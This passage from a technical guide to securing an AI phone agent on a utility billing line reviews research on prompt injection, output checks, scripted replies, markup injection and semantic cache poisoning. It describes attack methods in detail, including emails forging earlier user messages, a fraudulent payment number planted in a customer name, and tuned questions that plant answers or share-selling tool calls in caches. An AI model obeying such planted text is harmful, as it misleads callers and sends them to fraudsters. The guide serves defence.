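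Their proof compares two situations in which the agent receives exactly the same information. On the billing line, the information might be a note saying that a supervisor waived a late fee. In one situation the supervisor did waive it, and in the other an attacker planted the note. Because the input is the same, the agent must waive the fee with the same probability *p* in both:

chance of obeying the false note + chance of rejecting the true note = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

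At least one of the two error rates is therefore 50% or higher. An agent that accepts such notes 90% of the time will accept 90% of the forgeries, and one that accepts 10% will reject 90% of the genuine ones. A more capable model has the same problem because it still lacks the evidence to tell forged notes from genuine ones.

The proof assumes that an attacker can produce information that matches a genuine case in every respect, including anything the agent has verified. It doesn't show that this is possible in every system, and the paper says so. In the billing example, a waiver field that only staff can fill in removes the problem, because a planted comment no longer looks like a real waiver. The broader claim, that agents may always be vulnerable, rests on an informal argument that attackers can invent endless contexts while each form of verification covers only some of them. This is persuasive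 for an assistant that handles all of someone's email, but less so for a billing agent with four tools, because the supplier can list every action that matters and decide how to verify each one.

The supplier can also choose which error to risk. The two errors count equally in the proof, but wrongly rejecting a change of bank details only takes some of a customer's time, while wrongly accepting one could cost her a month's payment. The agent should therefore never accept new bank details from a note.

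Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how well false context works. An attacking model wrote emails to an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revised them after each failure. The user had asked only for a summary, but the attack made the assistant send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails that the attacker hadn't refined. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user. The attacker knew the assistant's instructions, which told it to act without asking for confirmation, so a more cautious assistant would probably have resisted more of the attacks.

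An attacker could do this kind of refining on a rented model instead of over the telephone, then submit the finished text once through the supplier's web form. Nasr and colleagues mention an automated method that needs 256,000 queries to tune one short piece of text, which is more than the billing line answers in three months. A text tuned on one model can also work on others. The emails written for Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded, unchanged, against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

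OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar practical conclusion from attacks on the company's own products. It reports that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack email that looked like routine correspondence about staff records and worked against ChatGPT in 50% of tests. Filters usually miss such messages because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

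OpenAI therefore recommends designing systems so that a successful manipulation does little damage. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Her employer gives her rules but expects some customers to deceive her, so separate software caps the refunds she can give. An attack needs a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. On the billing line, filtering deals with sources such as web-form comments, and limits on the agent's tools deal with sinks such as the payment-plan tool.

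In ChatGPT, OpenAI applies this idea by detecting when the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. The software then either blocks the transfer or shows the user what the agent would send and asks for approval. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but that article gives no rates for either defence. OpenAI also expects an extremely intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person does. That may be true when the deception contains a clue, but the proof above shows why intelligence can't be enough when there is none.

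### Checking a reply before the caller hears it

The last chance to catch a bad answer comes after the model has written it. Software can do some of this checking without another model, by extracting every amount, date, telephone number and bank account number from the draft and comparing them with the tool results and the supplier's approved records. It has to recognise "eighty pounds" and "£80" as the same figure. A draft that contains the attacker's bank details would fail the check because the supplier's records don't contain them.

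A comparison that checks only the amount will pass a false sentence containing the correct number. For example, if the supplier owes a customer £80 and the draft says the customer owes £80, the amount matches. The comparison therefore also needs to check who owes whom, which is easier when the agent states balances in fixed wording.

A second language model can judge sentences that simple rules can't, but Nasr and colleagues warn that models used as judges are open to the same kinds of attack as the models they judge. The judge will also approve a false late-fee limit that came from a planted passage if its task is to decide whether the retrieved passages support the draft.

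On a phone call, each check can make the caller wait longer, and the agent can't take back words the caller has already heard. The billing line has 150 ms left in its 1,000 ms budget, so a 250 ms check that runs in series, with everything else waiting for it, would exceed the budget by 100 ms.

The check on the caller's words can run alongside the other work. It starts when the final transcript is ready at 200 ms and finishes at 450 ms, before the model completes its first sentence at 700 ms. The software can therefore hold all speech and tool requests until the result arrives without adding delay.

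The reply is harder to check because its text doesn't exist until the model writes it. Suppose a reply has three sentences. The model finishes the first at 700 ms and needs another 300 ms for each of the others, so the full text is ready at 1,300 ms. Speech synthesis takes 150 ms to produce the first sound, and each check takes 250 ms, regardless of the text's length.

| Arrangement | First sound leaves at | What the caller may hear before a block |
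|---|---|---|
| No check | 850 ms | The whole reply |
| Check the whole reply, then synthesise it | 1,700 ms | Nothing |
| Check the whole reply while the agent speaks | 850 ms | The first 700 ms of speech |
| Check each sentence, then synthesise it | 1,100 ms | Earlier sentences that passed |
| Check each sentence during its synthesis, and release the sound when both finish | 950 ms | Earlier sentences that passed |

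Checking the whole reply before delivering it is the safest arrangement and by far the slowest. Hepburn's pizza agent works this way, using a safety toolkit called TrustyAI on OpenShift AI, Red Hat's platform for AI applications. The software screens the caller's message, passes it to a supervising model and, if necessary, to another model with tools, and then screens the finished answer. The program that coordinates the screening detectors can't handle streamed text, because the detectors need the complete text. Hepburn found that the agent ran slightly slower overall with the checks on, but he hadn't yet measured the difference.

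Checking the reply while the agent speaks keeps the delay at 850 ms. In this example, the caller hears 700 ms of speech before the check can stop the agent, or about two words at 150 words a minute. A customer who asked whether her payment arrived could already have heard "yes". With a slower check that takes 1.5 seconds, she would hear nearly two seconds, or about five words. The software also has to clear any audio queued at the telephone platform, or the agent will keep talking after the block.

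Holding back one sentence at a time is the best compromise for the billing line. Only the first check can lengthen the initial wait, because the software checks later sentences while the caller hears earlier ones. If the synthesiser prepares the sound during the check, the first sentence leaves at 950 ms, within the budget. The supplier pays for unheard synthesis only when a check fails.

Checking each sentence separately has a weakness, because a sentence can change the meaning of the one before it. The agent might say "You don't have to pay the late fee", and the check might then block the next sentence, which gives the condition that makes it true. An attacker could also have the agent read out an account number in two halves, neither of which looks like an account number. Each check should therefore include what the agent has already said in that reply. The supplier can also instruct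 the model to put a rule and its condition in the same sentence.

When a check blocks a reply, the agent still has to say something. Hepburn's agent tells the caller that it has detected unsuitable content and asks them to rephrase. An honest caller would find this odd after a false alarm, and an attacker would learn that a detector had reacted. The billing agent would do better to say that it can't confirm the answer and offer to transfer the call, in a sentence the supplier has approved in advance.

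If the agent has already spoken part of the answer, it should correct the error plainly, for example, "I gave you the wrong date. Your payment is due on the 14th." The software should also record only the words that were played in the conversation history, so the model doesn't later refer to a sentence the caller never heard. A correction works for a wrong date if the caller is still on the line, but it can't undo disclosing someone's address or balance. The supplier should therefore hold back any sentence containing personal data or payment details until it has been checked, even if this delays the reply. General advice about saving electricity can be checked while the agent speaks.

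## Writing and protecting scripted quick replies

The supplier can avoid the conflict between checking and speed by writing some replies before the call. Staff have time to approve the wording, and a finished recording starts 650 ms sooner than a reply the model writes. But staff don't see the name that software inserts during the call, and they can't know whether a script will answer the question a caller asks.

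### Five kinds of quick reply

The billing line uses five kinds of quick reply, which differ mainly in who controls the words.

| Kind | Example | Who controls the words |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recording | "Thank you for calling. We record all calls." | Staff |
| Template with slots | "Your bill of *amount* is due on *date*." | Staff, and anyone who can change the record that fills a slot |
| Set answer chosen by intent | The late-fee rule, when a caller asks about paying late | Staff write the answer, and a program decides when to play it |
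| Filler | "One moment, please." | Staff, or a small model during the call |
| Suggestion for a human operator | "I can email you a copy of the March bill." | A model drafts it, and the operator uses, edits or ignores it |

An intent is what the caller wants, such as a copy of a bill. A program scores the transcript against example questions for each script and plays the script that matches best. Many scripts contain slots.

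Operators use suggested replies after the billing agent has transferred a call to them. *Empowering Agents with Suggested Responses* (Chang) describes a Cisco product that lets operators use a suggestion as it is or change it. Barrionuevo-Valenzuela, Calderón-González and colleagues built a similar system for text chat (*Supporting human operators during customer service interactions with agentic-RAG*, 2026). It picks a topic for each customer message, retrieves similar past conversations on that topic and drafts three to eight replies.

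The researchers tried 58 test messages and judged the drafts by hand. They found 6% of the drafts about website problems and 48% of those about subscriptions inappropriate, meaning repetitive or unhelpful to the customer. A language model applying the same criteria judged only 26% of the subscription drafts inappropriate, so the supplier shouldn't rely on a model to filter suggestions.

The operator can catch errors in a draft if she has time to read it and can see where it came from. She can't spot a false late-fee limit from the wording alone, so her screen should show the approved passage each suggestion is based on. Bank details should come from a locked field that neither she nor the model can edit.

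### How agents fill the wait

The simplest fillers run on a timer. In Agora's sample settings, the software waits 1,500 ms and then plays a random phrase from a fixed list. The billing line's tool calls take 1,250 ms plus the database's time, so callers would hear a filler only when the database took more than 250 ms. Talkdesk's *AI Agent Platform*, the documentation for a contact-centre product, lists settings for up to ten messages for the first delay and ten more for later ones, and recommends keeping the first ones short and neutral.

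A filler can also be specific to one tool. NVIDIA's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes a speech-to-speech model for which developers write one message per tool. The software plays the message while the tool runs, and developers can match its length to the expected wait. The caller can't interrupt during this time, so she can't stop the request by speaking if she realises that the agent has misunderstood her.

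Other systems write the filler during the call. Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira (2026), in *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation in a Real-World Dialogue Robot*, tested this on a robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. A small classifier used the partial transcript to estimate when the visitor's intent had become predictable. A fast model then wrote an opening of at most ten Japanese characters, while a larger model prepared the main answer separately. The classifier acted before the visitor had finished speaking in 58% of cases.

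In *Thinking While Speaking*, Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues (2026) had a small model do all the talking to the user. It produces fillers while a large model reasons, searches or calls tools, and rephrases the large model's facts as they arrive. In *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a small module to acknowledge the user's request and then comment on the main model's progress.

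| System and task | Delay without a filler | Delay with a filler | What the researchers timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okafuji and colleagues, fixed filler | 2.45 s | 0.94 s | First sound from the robot |
| Okafuji and colleagues, opening written to fit | 2.45 s | 1.15 s | First sound from the robot |
| Srinivas and colleagues, ordinary conversation | 2.95 s | 0.54 s | First full sentence of text |
| Srinivas and colleagues, database search | 4.85 s | 0.98 s | First full sentence of text |
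| Srinivas and colleagues, email tool | 7.24 s | 0.48 s | First full sentence of text |
| Ao and colleagues, spoken arithmetic problems | 12.82 s | 0.36 s | Total silence while the model reasons |

None of these tests used a telephone line, and the first five rows exclude speech recognition time. A filler can delay the answer. In the arithmetic test, the commentary was often still playing when the answer was ready, which added 4.34 s on average.

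Cisco's early openings, described by Lukacsy and Jain, are more than filler because the final answer has to continue from them. One example, "I'm happy to help…", is an awkward start if the supplier then has to refuse the request.

Fixed fillers are the better choice for the billing line. In the mall, they started 0.21 s sooner than openings written to fit the conversation, and nothing a caller says can change their wording. The written openings shortened the pause before the main answer from 0.74 to 0.43 s, but 20 of the 251 disrupted the conversation. For example, when one visitor asked where a named shop was, the robot asked whether he was looking for something. Visitors' ratings showed no significant difference, though with only 30 questionnaires per version, the test could have missed a difference.

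### Markup in slots and other documented flaws

Synthesisers and telephone platforms accept commands mixed with words. Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML) uses tags in angle brackets to control pauses, pitch and pronunciation. TwiML, the markup language of the communications company Twilio, uses similar tags to control the call, for example to dial a number or hang up. Both are forms of XML, a general format for tagged text.

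Pasting a slot's value straight into this markup is dangerous. If a customer's name contains a tag, the receiving program cannot distinguish a tag entered on a sign-up form from one in the original script, so it carries out the command. Symbiotic Security's *XML Injection*, a code-scanning rule, looks for TwiML built this way and warns that an attacker could place unauthorised calls, send messages or change how a call behaves.

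SSML injection usually gives an attacker less power, but it can defeat a check on the written text. SSML has a tag that makes the synthesiser speak different words from the written ones, so the log could show a harmless sentence while the caller hears something else.

Web searches in October 2026 for both kinds of injection found no public reports of their use against a phone agent. This is weak evidence of safety, because companies have little reason to publicise such attacks. But the coding mistake is well understood and takes little work to fix.

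Escaping fixes this by replacing XML's special characters with codes that the receiving program reads as ordinary text. Unofficial guidance from dipsylala lists five such characters: the two angle brackets, the ampersand, and single and double quotation marks. It also recommends building XML with a library instead of joining pieces of text. The software should escape each slot value and any text from the language model once, when it builds the markup, because escaping twice can make the synthesiser read part of a code aloud.

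Checking that the result is valid XML isn't enough. NICE CXone's *SSML for TTS*, which documents another contact-centre product, requires scripts to be valid, a rule that would catch a broken tag but accept a complete one supplied by an outsider. Escaping also depends on where the text is going. Twilio's *Don't let your users get pwned via email HTML injection* (2022) describes the same mistake in emails, so a name escaped for speech needs separate handling in a follow-up email.

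Documented flaws in other systems show how speech and commands can be confused. On LiveKit's forum, a developer reported that an agent sometimes spoke an internal audio marker aloud. The advice was to remove such markers in code, which would be more reliable than changing the model's instructions. VulDB's *jishi node-sonos-http-api 3776f0e (Mar 22, 2025) OS Command Injection*, a user-submitted report, describes home-speaker software that placed text meant for speech inside a command to the computer. An attacker could therefore use a crafted message to run other commands on that computer.

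The third flaw affected phone agents directly and did not involve markup. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2878* (2026) describes a development server in Pipecat, one of the frameworks used in the Spanish telephone tests. The server accepted connections without authentication, so an outsider who knew the identifier of someone else's active call could make the server end that call using the operator's Twilio credentials. By default only the developer's computer can reach this server, but developers often expose it to the internet to receive test calls. The server needed to check that the person supplying the identifier had authority over that call. Escaping would not have helped, because the identifier was valid.

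### Weak points that follow from the design

The remaining weaknesses plausibly follow from how quick replies work. None comes from a reported attack on a phone agent, but laboratory results are relevant to some of them.

A program can match a caller to the wrong script. Questions about stopping a payment plan and restarting one share most of their words, and the speech recogniser may miss the word that distinguishes them. Suppose scripts supply 30% of the line's 80,000 monthly replies and the program picks the wrong one 2% of the time. Callers would hear 480 answers a month that staff had approved for a different question. Checking the wording won't catch these errors, because the wording is correct.

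A careless or malicious edit to a script can also reach many callers quickly. A script used in 5% of replies plays about 133 times a day. If someone changes it at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, about 350 callers could hear the new version. An edited script plays word for word, whereas a poisoned passage does harm only if the search retrieves it and it influences the model's reply.

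Callers can mistake a filler for a promise. The example message in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* begins with "Sure", and so does one of Agora's sample phrases. The word is harmless before a calculation, but a caller who asks for a payment plan may take it as agreement before the software has checked whether she qualifies. On a benchmark of spoken requests, the NVIDIA model chose the right tools with all the right details in only 33% of cases, so "Sure" could often precede a request that fails.

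Fillers written by a small model can also contradict the answer that follows. Srinivas and colleagues used a classifier to measure this in conversations about tasks such as bookings. It marked 14 to 19% of fillers as contradictory for four of the seven small models. Fillers from larger versions of the small model tended to be marked more often. In simpler everyday conversations, the rate for the same four models was 2 to 4%. These rates are rough because the classifier makes mistakes, especially in long conversations.

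The design has another security problem, because the caller hears only the small model. A guardrail on the large model's output would miss any errors the small model introduces when rewording it. In the task conversations, the classifier flagged about 17% of sentences based on the large model's answer as unsupported by it, again for four of the small models. The last check therefore has to come after the small model. On the billing line, such a check takes 250 ms, which uses up much of the time a filler is meant to save.

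Whatever the agent says usually goes into the conversation history, and the model reads it on the next turn. Ao and colleagues deliberately add each spoken comment to the model's input so that the final answer is consistent with it. This helps when the comment is right, but in one of their constructed examples the comment is wrong. The user says the shore is 64 seconds away, the model says this must mean 64 feet, and the user corrects it.

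If "Sure, I can set that up" is saved in the conversation history on the billing line, the model could treat it as a decision already made. These studies didn't measure how often a model would act on such a line, but the same tendency makes forged conversation history useful to an attacker. If fillers are left out of the history, the model has no record of what a caller means by "But you said you could."

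Slot values add to the risk. If a customer's name contains an instruction and the greeting that includes the name goes into the history, the model will later read that instruction as part of the agent's own words.

### Hardening the scripts

The supplier should begin with the slots, because outsiders can change some of the records that fill them. Each slot needs a type, a limit, a source and a safe response for when the value fails its check.

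| Slot | Accepted value | Source | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer name | Letters, spaces, hyphens, full stops and apostrophes, up to 40 characters | Customer record | Leave out the name |
| Amount | A number from £0 to £2,000 | Billing software | Transfer the call |
| Due date | A real date within the next 60 days | Billing software | Transfer the call |
| Payment telephone number | One of two approved numbers | List that the payments team controls | Play a script without a number |

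The name rule has to allow letters from any alphabet and the apostrophe in O'Neill. Because the apostrophe is one of XML's special characters, the software still needs to escape names that pass the check. Some people have names longer than 40 characters, but leaving their name out of a greeting does them little harm.

Lists of approved values work for any detail that has only a few correct values. If the supplier has two payment numbers, the software should store a code for each and look up the number when it builds the sentence. An attacker who changes the customer's record can then only swap one genuine number for the other.

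Every version of a script should include its text, slots, expiry date and the names of the two people who approved it, neither of whom should have written the change. If the script is recorded, a reviewer has to listen to the audio, because it may not match the written text. The software should then store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, and block playback if the hash has changed.

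Two people need about 13 hours in total to review all 40 scripts once, if each spends ten minutes per script. One person on duty can be allowed to withdraw a script or restore an earlier approved version that hasn't expired, while any new wording still needs two approvals. This addresses the usual objection to a second reviewer, which is that it delays urgent corrections.

The software should also record the state of the call and permit each script only in certain states. For example, "Your payment plan is set up" should play only after the payment-plan tool has returned success, and a script that gives a balance should play only after the caller has passed the identity checks. Like the access rights for passages, these states must come from tool results and completed checks, not from the model.

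Call states also limit the damage from a wrong match. If the top two scripts have similar scores, or the best score is low, the agent should ask a short question such as "Do you want to stop your plan or restart it?" Staff can set these score limits by testing recorded questions, including pairs that differ by one important word. The agent should not change an account based on a match alone.

Fillers should report only that the agent is working. They can be phrases like "One moment, please" or "Let me check that", but not "Sure", "No problem" or "I'm setting that up now", which make promises. "I can see your account" also reveals to a stranger that the account exists, so it shouldn't play before the identity checks. OpenAI's *voice prompting*, a guide to its Realtime 2 voice model, recommends short phrases to avoid silence and clear rules on when the model must ask for confirmation before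 changing anything. On the billing line, those rules need to be in software as well as in the model's instructions.

The software can save the script's identifier and checked slot values in the history, then build a plain record for the model, such as "The agent asked the caller to wait." This record describes what happened without implying that anyone approved the request. Approval of a payment plan should depend only on the call state, which the payment-plan tool can check itself.

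### A fraudulent number in a customer's name

One of the billing line's scripts reads, "Thanks, *name*. Your bill of *amount* is due on *date*." An attacker uses a poorly protected web form to change the name on Ann Lee's account to "Ann Lee, our payment line is now 020 7946 0123". Ann then calls to ask when her bill is due.

| Step | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Read the name | The software accepts all 46 characters | The software rejects the name because it contains digits and a comma and is too long |
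| Fill the script | It inserts the whole text | It uses the version without a name |
| Check the finished sentence | It runs no check, because the model didn't write the sentence | It looks for telephone numbers and compares them with the approved list |
| Speak | "Thanks, Ann Lee, our payment line is now 020 7946 0123. Your bill of £86.40 is due on 14 March." | "Thanks. Your bill of £86.40 is due on 14 March." |
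| Save the history | It stores the full sentence, including the number | It stores the script's identifier, the amount and the date |
| Follow up | Nobody notices | A member of staff receives an alert and corrects the record |

Before hardening, the harm can also continue after the greeting. If Ann later asks the agent to repeat the payment number, the model may copy it from the conversation history.

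Escaping alone would have changed nothing, because the text contains no tags. It prevents commands from running but does not remove a false sentence written in plain English.

The name rule isn't perfect either. An attacker could avoid digits by writing the telephone number in words, but this number alone would take 46 characters, which is over the 40-character limit. "Ann please ring the number we texted" uses only letters and fits within the limit, and the attack would work if the attacker had also sent Ann a text message. Limiting names to two or three words would block this message but also reject many real names.

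The safest option is to leave names out of every script that mentions a payment. This makes the reply slightly less personal, but the supplier no longer has to decide what counts as a name.

### Letting the model only choose a reply

Scripts can also restrict the language model, so that it can choose an approved reply or action but can't write any words the caller hears. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls this the action-selector pattern.

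On the billing line it would work as follows:

1. The model receives the caller's question and a list of the 40 scripts, each with a number and a short description.
2. It outputs one number.
3. The software rejects anything that isn't a number on the list, then checks that the call state permits that script.
4. The software fills the slots from checked records and sends the sentence to the synthesiser.
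5. The results of any lookup go into the slots and never back to the model.

Step 5 protects the agent from indirect injection by keeping account comments and poisoned passages out of the model's input. The design also prevents a successful direct injection from producing new false statements. Even if a caller persuades the model to ignore all its instructions, the model can't invent bank details or offer a discount that has no script.

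The caller can still influence the choice. If "I'll transfer you to our staff" is permitted at that point, she can probably get the agent to play it. The model can also choose a misleading reply by mistake, as when a garbled transcript leads it to the wrong rule. Choosing from a list isn't easy for current voice models. On the benchmark of spoken requests, *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* scored 82.5% on a measure that combines missed and unnecessary tools, and Google's Gemini Live 3.1 scored 81.7%. The NVIDIA model was only 42.2% accurate at filling in the details of each request, which is another reason to have software fill the slots.

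The pattern also doesn't protect against false text in the scripts or in the records used to fill the slots. Ann Lee's fraudulent greeting would still play, because the model would have chosen the right script.

If the designer breaks step 5 and lets the model read private data, an attacker with full control of the model could in theory still make it reveal a PIN through the order of its scripted replies. Three choices from 40 scripts can form 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 sequences, enough to represent every four-digit PIN. Call states would reduce the number of sequences, but keeping PINs out of the model's input prevents the leak entirely.

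This protection makes the agent less flexible. A script can state the amount of a bill, but it can't explain an unusual combination of a tariff change, a missed reading and a refund. A caller who asks two things at once may get an answer to only one. If the 40 scripts covered 60% of what callers ask, the other 32,000 replies a month would have to be clarifying questions or transfers to staff. Adding 200 scripts would help, but reviewing them would take about 67 hours by the same ten-minute estimate, and each new script could be matched to the wrong question.

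The supplier can apply the pattern to only part of the call. The model should only choose among scripts when the subject is bank details, payment numbers, identity checks or payment plans, because these have few correct answers and mistakes are expensive. It can write its own answers to general questions, such as how to read a meter. A caller could try to raise a payment question in the freer part of the conversation, so the software should block any model-written reply that contains payment details and play the approved script instead.

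## Securing cached and prefetched answers

Scripts cover only the questions that staff expected. For other questions, the supplier can save time by reusing something the agent found or said earlier. But the stored answer may have come from a stranger's call, or may not fit the next caller's question.

### What a semantic cache reuses

An ordinary cache reuses a result only when the new question is identical to an old one, which rarely happens in conversation. *KGCache* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from a database of linked facts. In its tests, no question was repeated word for word, so exact matching never found a reusable result. Matching by meaning found one for up to 8.2% of questions.

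A semantic cache matches by meaning. It compares the embedding of a new question *q* with the embedding of each stored question *k*, and reuses the stored result when

similarity(*q*, *k*) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator sets. If no stored question reaches the threshold, the system does the work as usual and stores the new result. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, give a default threshold of 0.8 for Microsoft's Azure and for GPTCache, a widely used open-source cache, and 0.75 for Amazon's AWS.

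Some caches store final answers and others store retrieved passages. On the billing line, reusing a final answer skips both retrieval and the model, which saves up to 500 of the 850 ms, less the time for the lookup. Reusing passages saves at most 100 ms, but the model still reads the caller's question and writes a new answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that a poisoned answer cache is worse than a poisoned document collection, because the stored answer goes straight to the user.

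### Fetching passages before the caller asks

A passage cache can also be filled in advance. *VoiceAgentRAG* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Salesforce AI Research that splits the work between two agents. Each time the caller speaks, the slow agent uses a language model to predict three to five likely follow-up topics, then fetches passages on them while the caller listens to the current reply. The fast agent answers the caller, checking the cache first and searching the main database only if the cache has nothing similar enough.

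The researchers tested this on ten scripted conversations of 20 questions each, about a fictional software company whose documents were split into 76 passages. The cache returned a result for 150 of the 200 questions, or 75%. For those questions, retrieval took 0.35 ms instead of 110 ms, which is 316 times faster.

A caller would notice much less of a difference. The 0.35 ms excludes the time to embed the question, which was about 200 ms with the remote service the researchers used. The language model then took between 500 and 8,000 ms to answer, and they say this variation hid the saving in the total response time. A hit can also return the wrong passages. The hit rate was 75% at the chosen threshold of 0.40, and lowering the threshold to 0.30 raised it to 90% but brought in more irrelevant passages.

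The billing line probably doesn't need this cache. Most of the 110 ms was spent reaching a database over the internet, and the supplier's 2,000 passages are few enough to search on its own server. Their embeddings would need about 12 MB of memory at 1,536 numbers each, the size used in the test. The telecom pipeline described earlier searched locally in 8 ms on average.

If the supplier has to use a remote database, each call should have its own passage cache, which the software deletes when the call ends. The cache needs the same access filter as the main search, or a household caller could receive passages fetched for a business customer. *VoiceAgentRAG* keeps entries for five minutes by default, so a passage could stay in use for that long after staff withdraw it.

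### Why different questions can match

Computer security normally relies on hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a short key. In a good hash function, changing one character of the text changes the key completely and unpredictably. This property, called the avalanche effect, makes it very hard for an attacker to produce a different text with a chosen key.

A semantic cache must give "When's my bill due?" and "What date do I have to pay by?" nearly the same key, or it couldn't reuse the answer when a caller rephrases the question. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes collisions, meaning matches between questions that need different answers, unavoidable. A stricter similarity threshold reduces collisions but also rejects more of the rephrased questions that the cache is meant to match.

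They also give a lower bound on the share of wrong hits. For any one cached answer,

share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − (share of questions the answer suits ÷ share of questions that hit it)

If a cached answer suits 30% of questions but 40% of questions hit it, the bound is 1 − 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25. Out of 1,000 questions, 400 hit the answer and it suits only 300. Even if all 300 are among the hits, the other 100 callers, a quarter of the hits, get the wrong answer. The bound depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so it also applies to a billing line, where no single answer would suit 30% of the questions. An answer that suits 300 callers a month and gets 400 hits is wrong at least 100 times.

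The bound comes from simple counting and is uninformative when fewer questions hit the answer than it suits. If the answer suits 30% of questions and only 20% hit it, the formula gives a negative number, but all of those hits could still be wrong.

Wrong hits seem to be common even with ordinary questions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues replayed 63,796 real prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, through a cache with a threshold of 0.90. The dataset labels which prompts ask for the same thing, and by those labels 84.2% of the hits were invalid. People ask chatbots about many different topics, so a billing line with a few hundred recurring questions should have a lower rate of wrong hits. But the test included no attacker, and 0.90 is stricter than the cloud defaults.

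### Planting an answer for somebody else's question

An attacker can deliberately cause wrong hits without direct access to the cache. In the key-collision attack that Zhang, Liu and colleagues designed, the attacker sends a message containing instructions for the model, plus text tuned to give the whole message nearly the same key as an ordinary question. The model follows the instructions, and the cache stores its answer. When another user asks the ordinary question, the cache returns that answer.

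The researchers tested this with 50 ordinary questions and a threshold of 0.8. The more successful version of the attack made about 86% of the questions hit the planted entry, averaged over two kinds of cache. It checked each attempt against the target system, which is slow and easy to notice. A version that did most of its work on the attacker's computer had a hit rate of 80 to 83%. On the AWS and Azure caching services, the two versions had hit rates of 78 to 88%.

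Caching an agent's tool calls makes the attack more dangerous. In a test where the cache stored tool requests and their results, 90.6% of attempts hit the planted entry, and the agent's tool-selection score fell from 93.2% to 8.7%. In a demonstration on a trading agent, the attacker planted an entry containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When a user later asked about market news, the agent sold the shares from his account.

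Adding secret text to every question before computing its key lowered the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points. Giving each user a separate cache stopped the attack on other users but removed most of the benefit of caching, since one person rarely asks the same thing twice.

Wu and colleagues poisoned caches with ordinary sentences, without tuning the text. Each message repeated the target question, which kept it close in meaning to that question, and added either a plain request or false background to make the model give the answer they wanted. Across these versions and one with a crude injection phrase, the attack succeeded in 76 to 93% of attempts on the caching services of AWS, Azure and Alibaba. In GPTCache, 95.7% of rephrased versions of a target question also returned the planted answer, so the attacker doesn't have to guess a victim's exact words.

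Filters did poorly because the messages look harmless. Three injection classifiers voting together caught none of the messages that relied on false background and contained no tuned text.

In *LaCache*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates for ordinary wording. Only 9 to 17% of such messages matched the target question when they contained no tuned text. The two teams used different embedding models and wrote their messages differently, which may explain the gap. Similarity scores can't be compared between models. Liang and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.904 for one model and 0.556 for another to keep matching all 500 harmless rephrasings in a set. A supplier that copies a threshold of 0.8 from someone else's settings therefore doesn't know how strict that threshold will be with its own model.

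### Checking the first words of a fresh answer

*LaCache* defends the cache by comparing answers instead of questions. An attacker can freely tune the question she plants, but she can't choose how the model would answer an honest caller. When a new question matches one in the cache, the system therefore generates the first 20 tokens (about 15 words) of a fresh answer and compares them with the first 20 tokens of the stored answer. If they are similar enough, the caller gets the stored answer. Otherwise the model finishes the fresh one.

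The defence rests on two assumptions:

- **The planted answer differs clearly in meaning from the correct one.** The researchers call this semantic separability.
- **The difference already shows in the first 20 tokens.** They call this prefix coherency.

If *D* is the distance between the two full answers and *r* is the share of that distance present in their openings, the assumptions together require

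*r* × *D* > δ

where δ is the distance beyond which two texts count as different. The comparison mistakes two such texts for a match with probability at most *p*, so the defence detects the attack with probability at least 1 − *p*. In a test with 500 random pairs of questions, *p* was zero. The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker tunes her question, because the proof never mentions the question.

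With the default models, LaCache reduced the share of tuned attacks that hit the cache from 80–97% to 0–14%, counting only attacks in which the model had given the planted answer. It kept 93% of the hits on harmless rephrasings, and 87.7% when the researchers put the same question inside two different bits of small talk. The small-talk test is probably closer to how people speak on the phone.

Each check took 68.6 ms on two H100 processors, or 108.5 ms without a faster method of generating the opening. The system saved an estimated 73 to 97% as much computation as a cache normally does, depending on the hit rate and the length of the answers.

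On the billing line, a checked cache hit would start playing after about 520 ms (200 for recognition, 100 for retrieval, 70 for the check and 150 for synthesis), compared with 850 ms for a new answer. The sum includes retrieval because a model needs the right passages to begin a fresh answer about the supplier's late fee, whereas the test questions concerned public facts. Reading those passages would make the check take longer than 70 ms. If the knowledge base is poisoned, the fresh answer will agree with the false cached one.

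### One wrong digit

A cached answer might give the payment line as 020 7946 0128 when the real number is 020 7946 0123. Only the last digit is wrong, but callers who dial the cached number would reach a fraudster.

Liang and colleagues didn't test a telephone number, but two of their examples are similar. A poisoned answer that named Sydney as Australia's capital scored 0.824 against the opening of the genuine answer, and one that said water boils at 80 degrees scored 0.827. The researchers point out that harmless answers scored higher, at 0.969 and 0.952, but the pass mark for this pair of models was 0.70, so both false answers would have reached the user. An answer with a single wrong digit would probably score even higher, because all its other words are correct.

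Raising the pass mark to 0.83 would stop those two examples but also reject many harmless pairs, which averaged 0.870, with a tenth scoring below 0.734. The check may also miss the wrong digit if it comes after the first 20 tokens, as it could when the answer begins with the line's opening hours.

The paper acknowledges that its guarantee doesn't cover subtle misinformation, but says such attacks are harder to carry out and of limited value to an attacker. The claim of limited value is hard to accept for a phone line that takes payments, because the false information most profitable to an attacker there is also among the most subtle.

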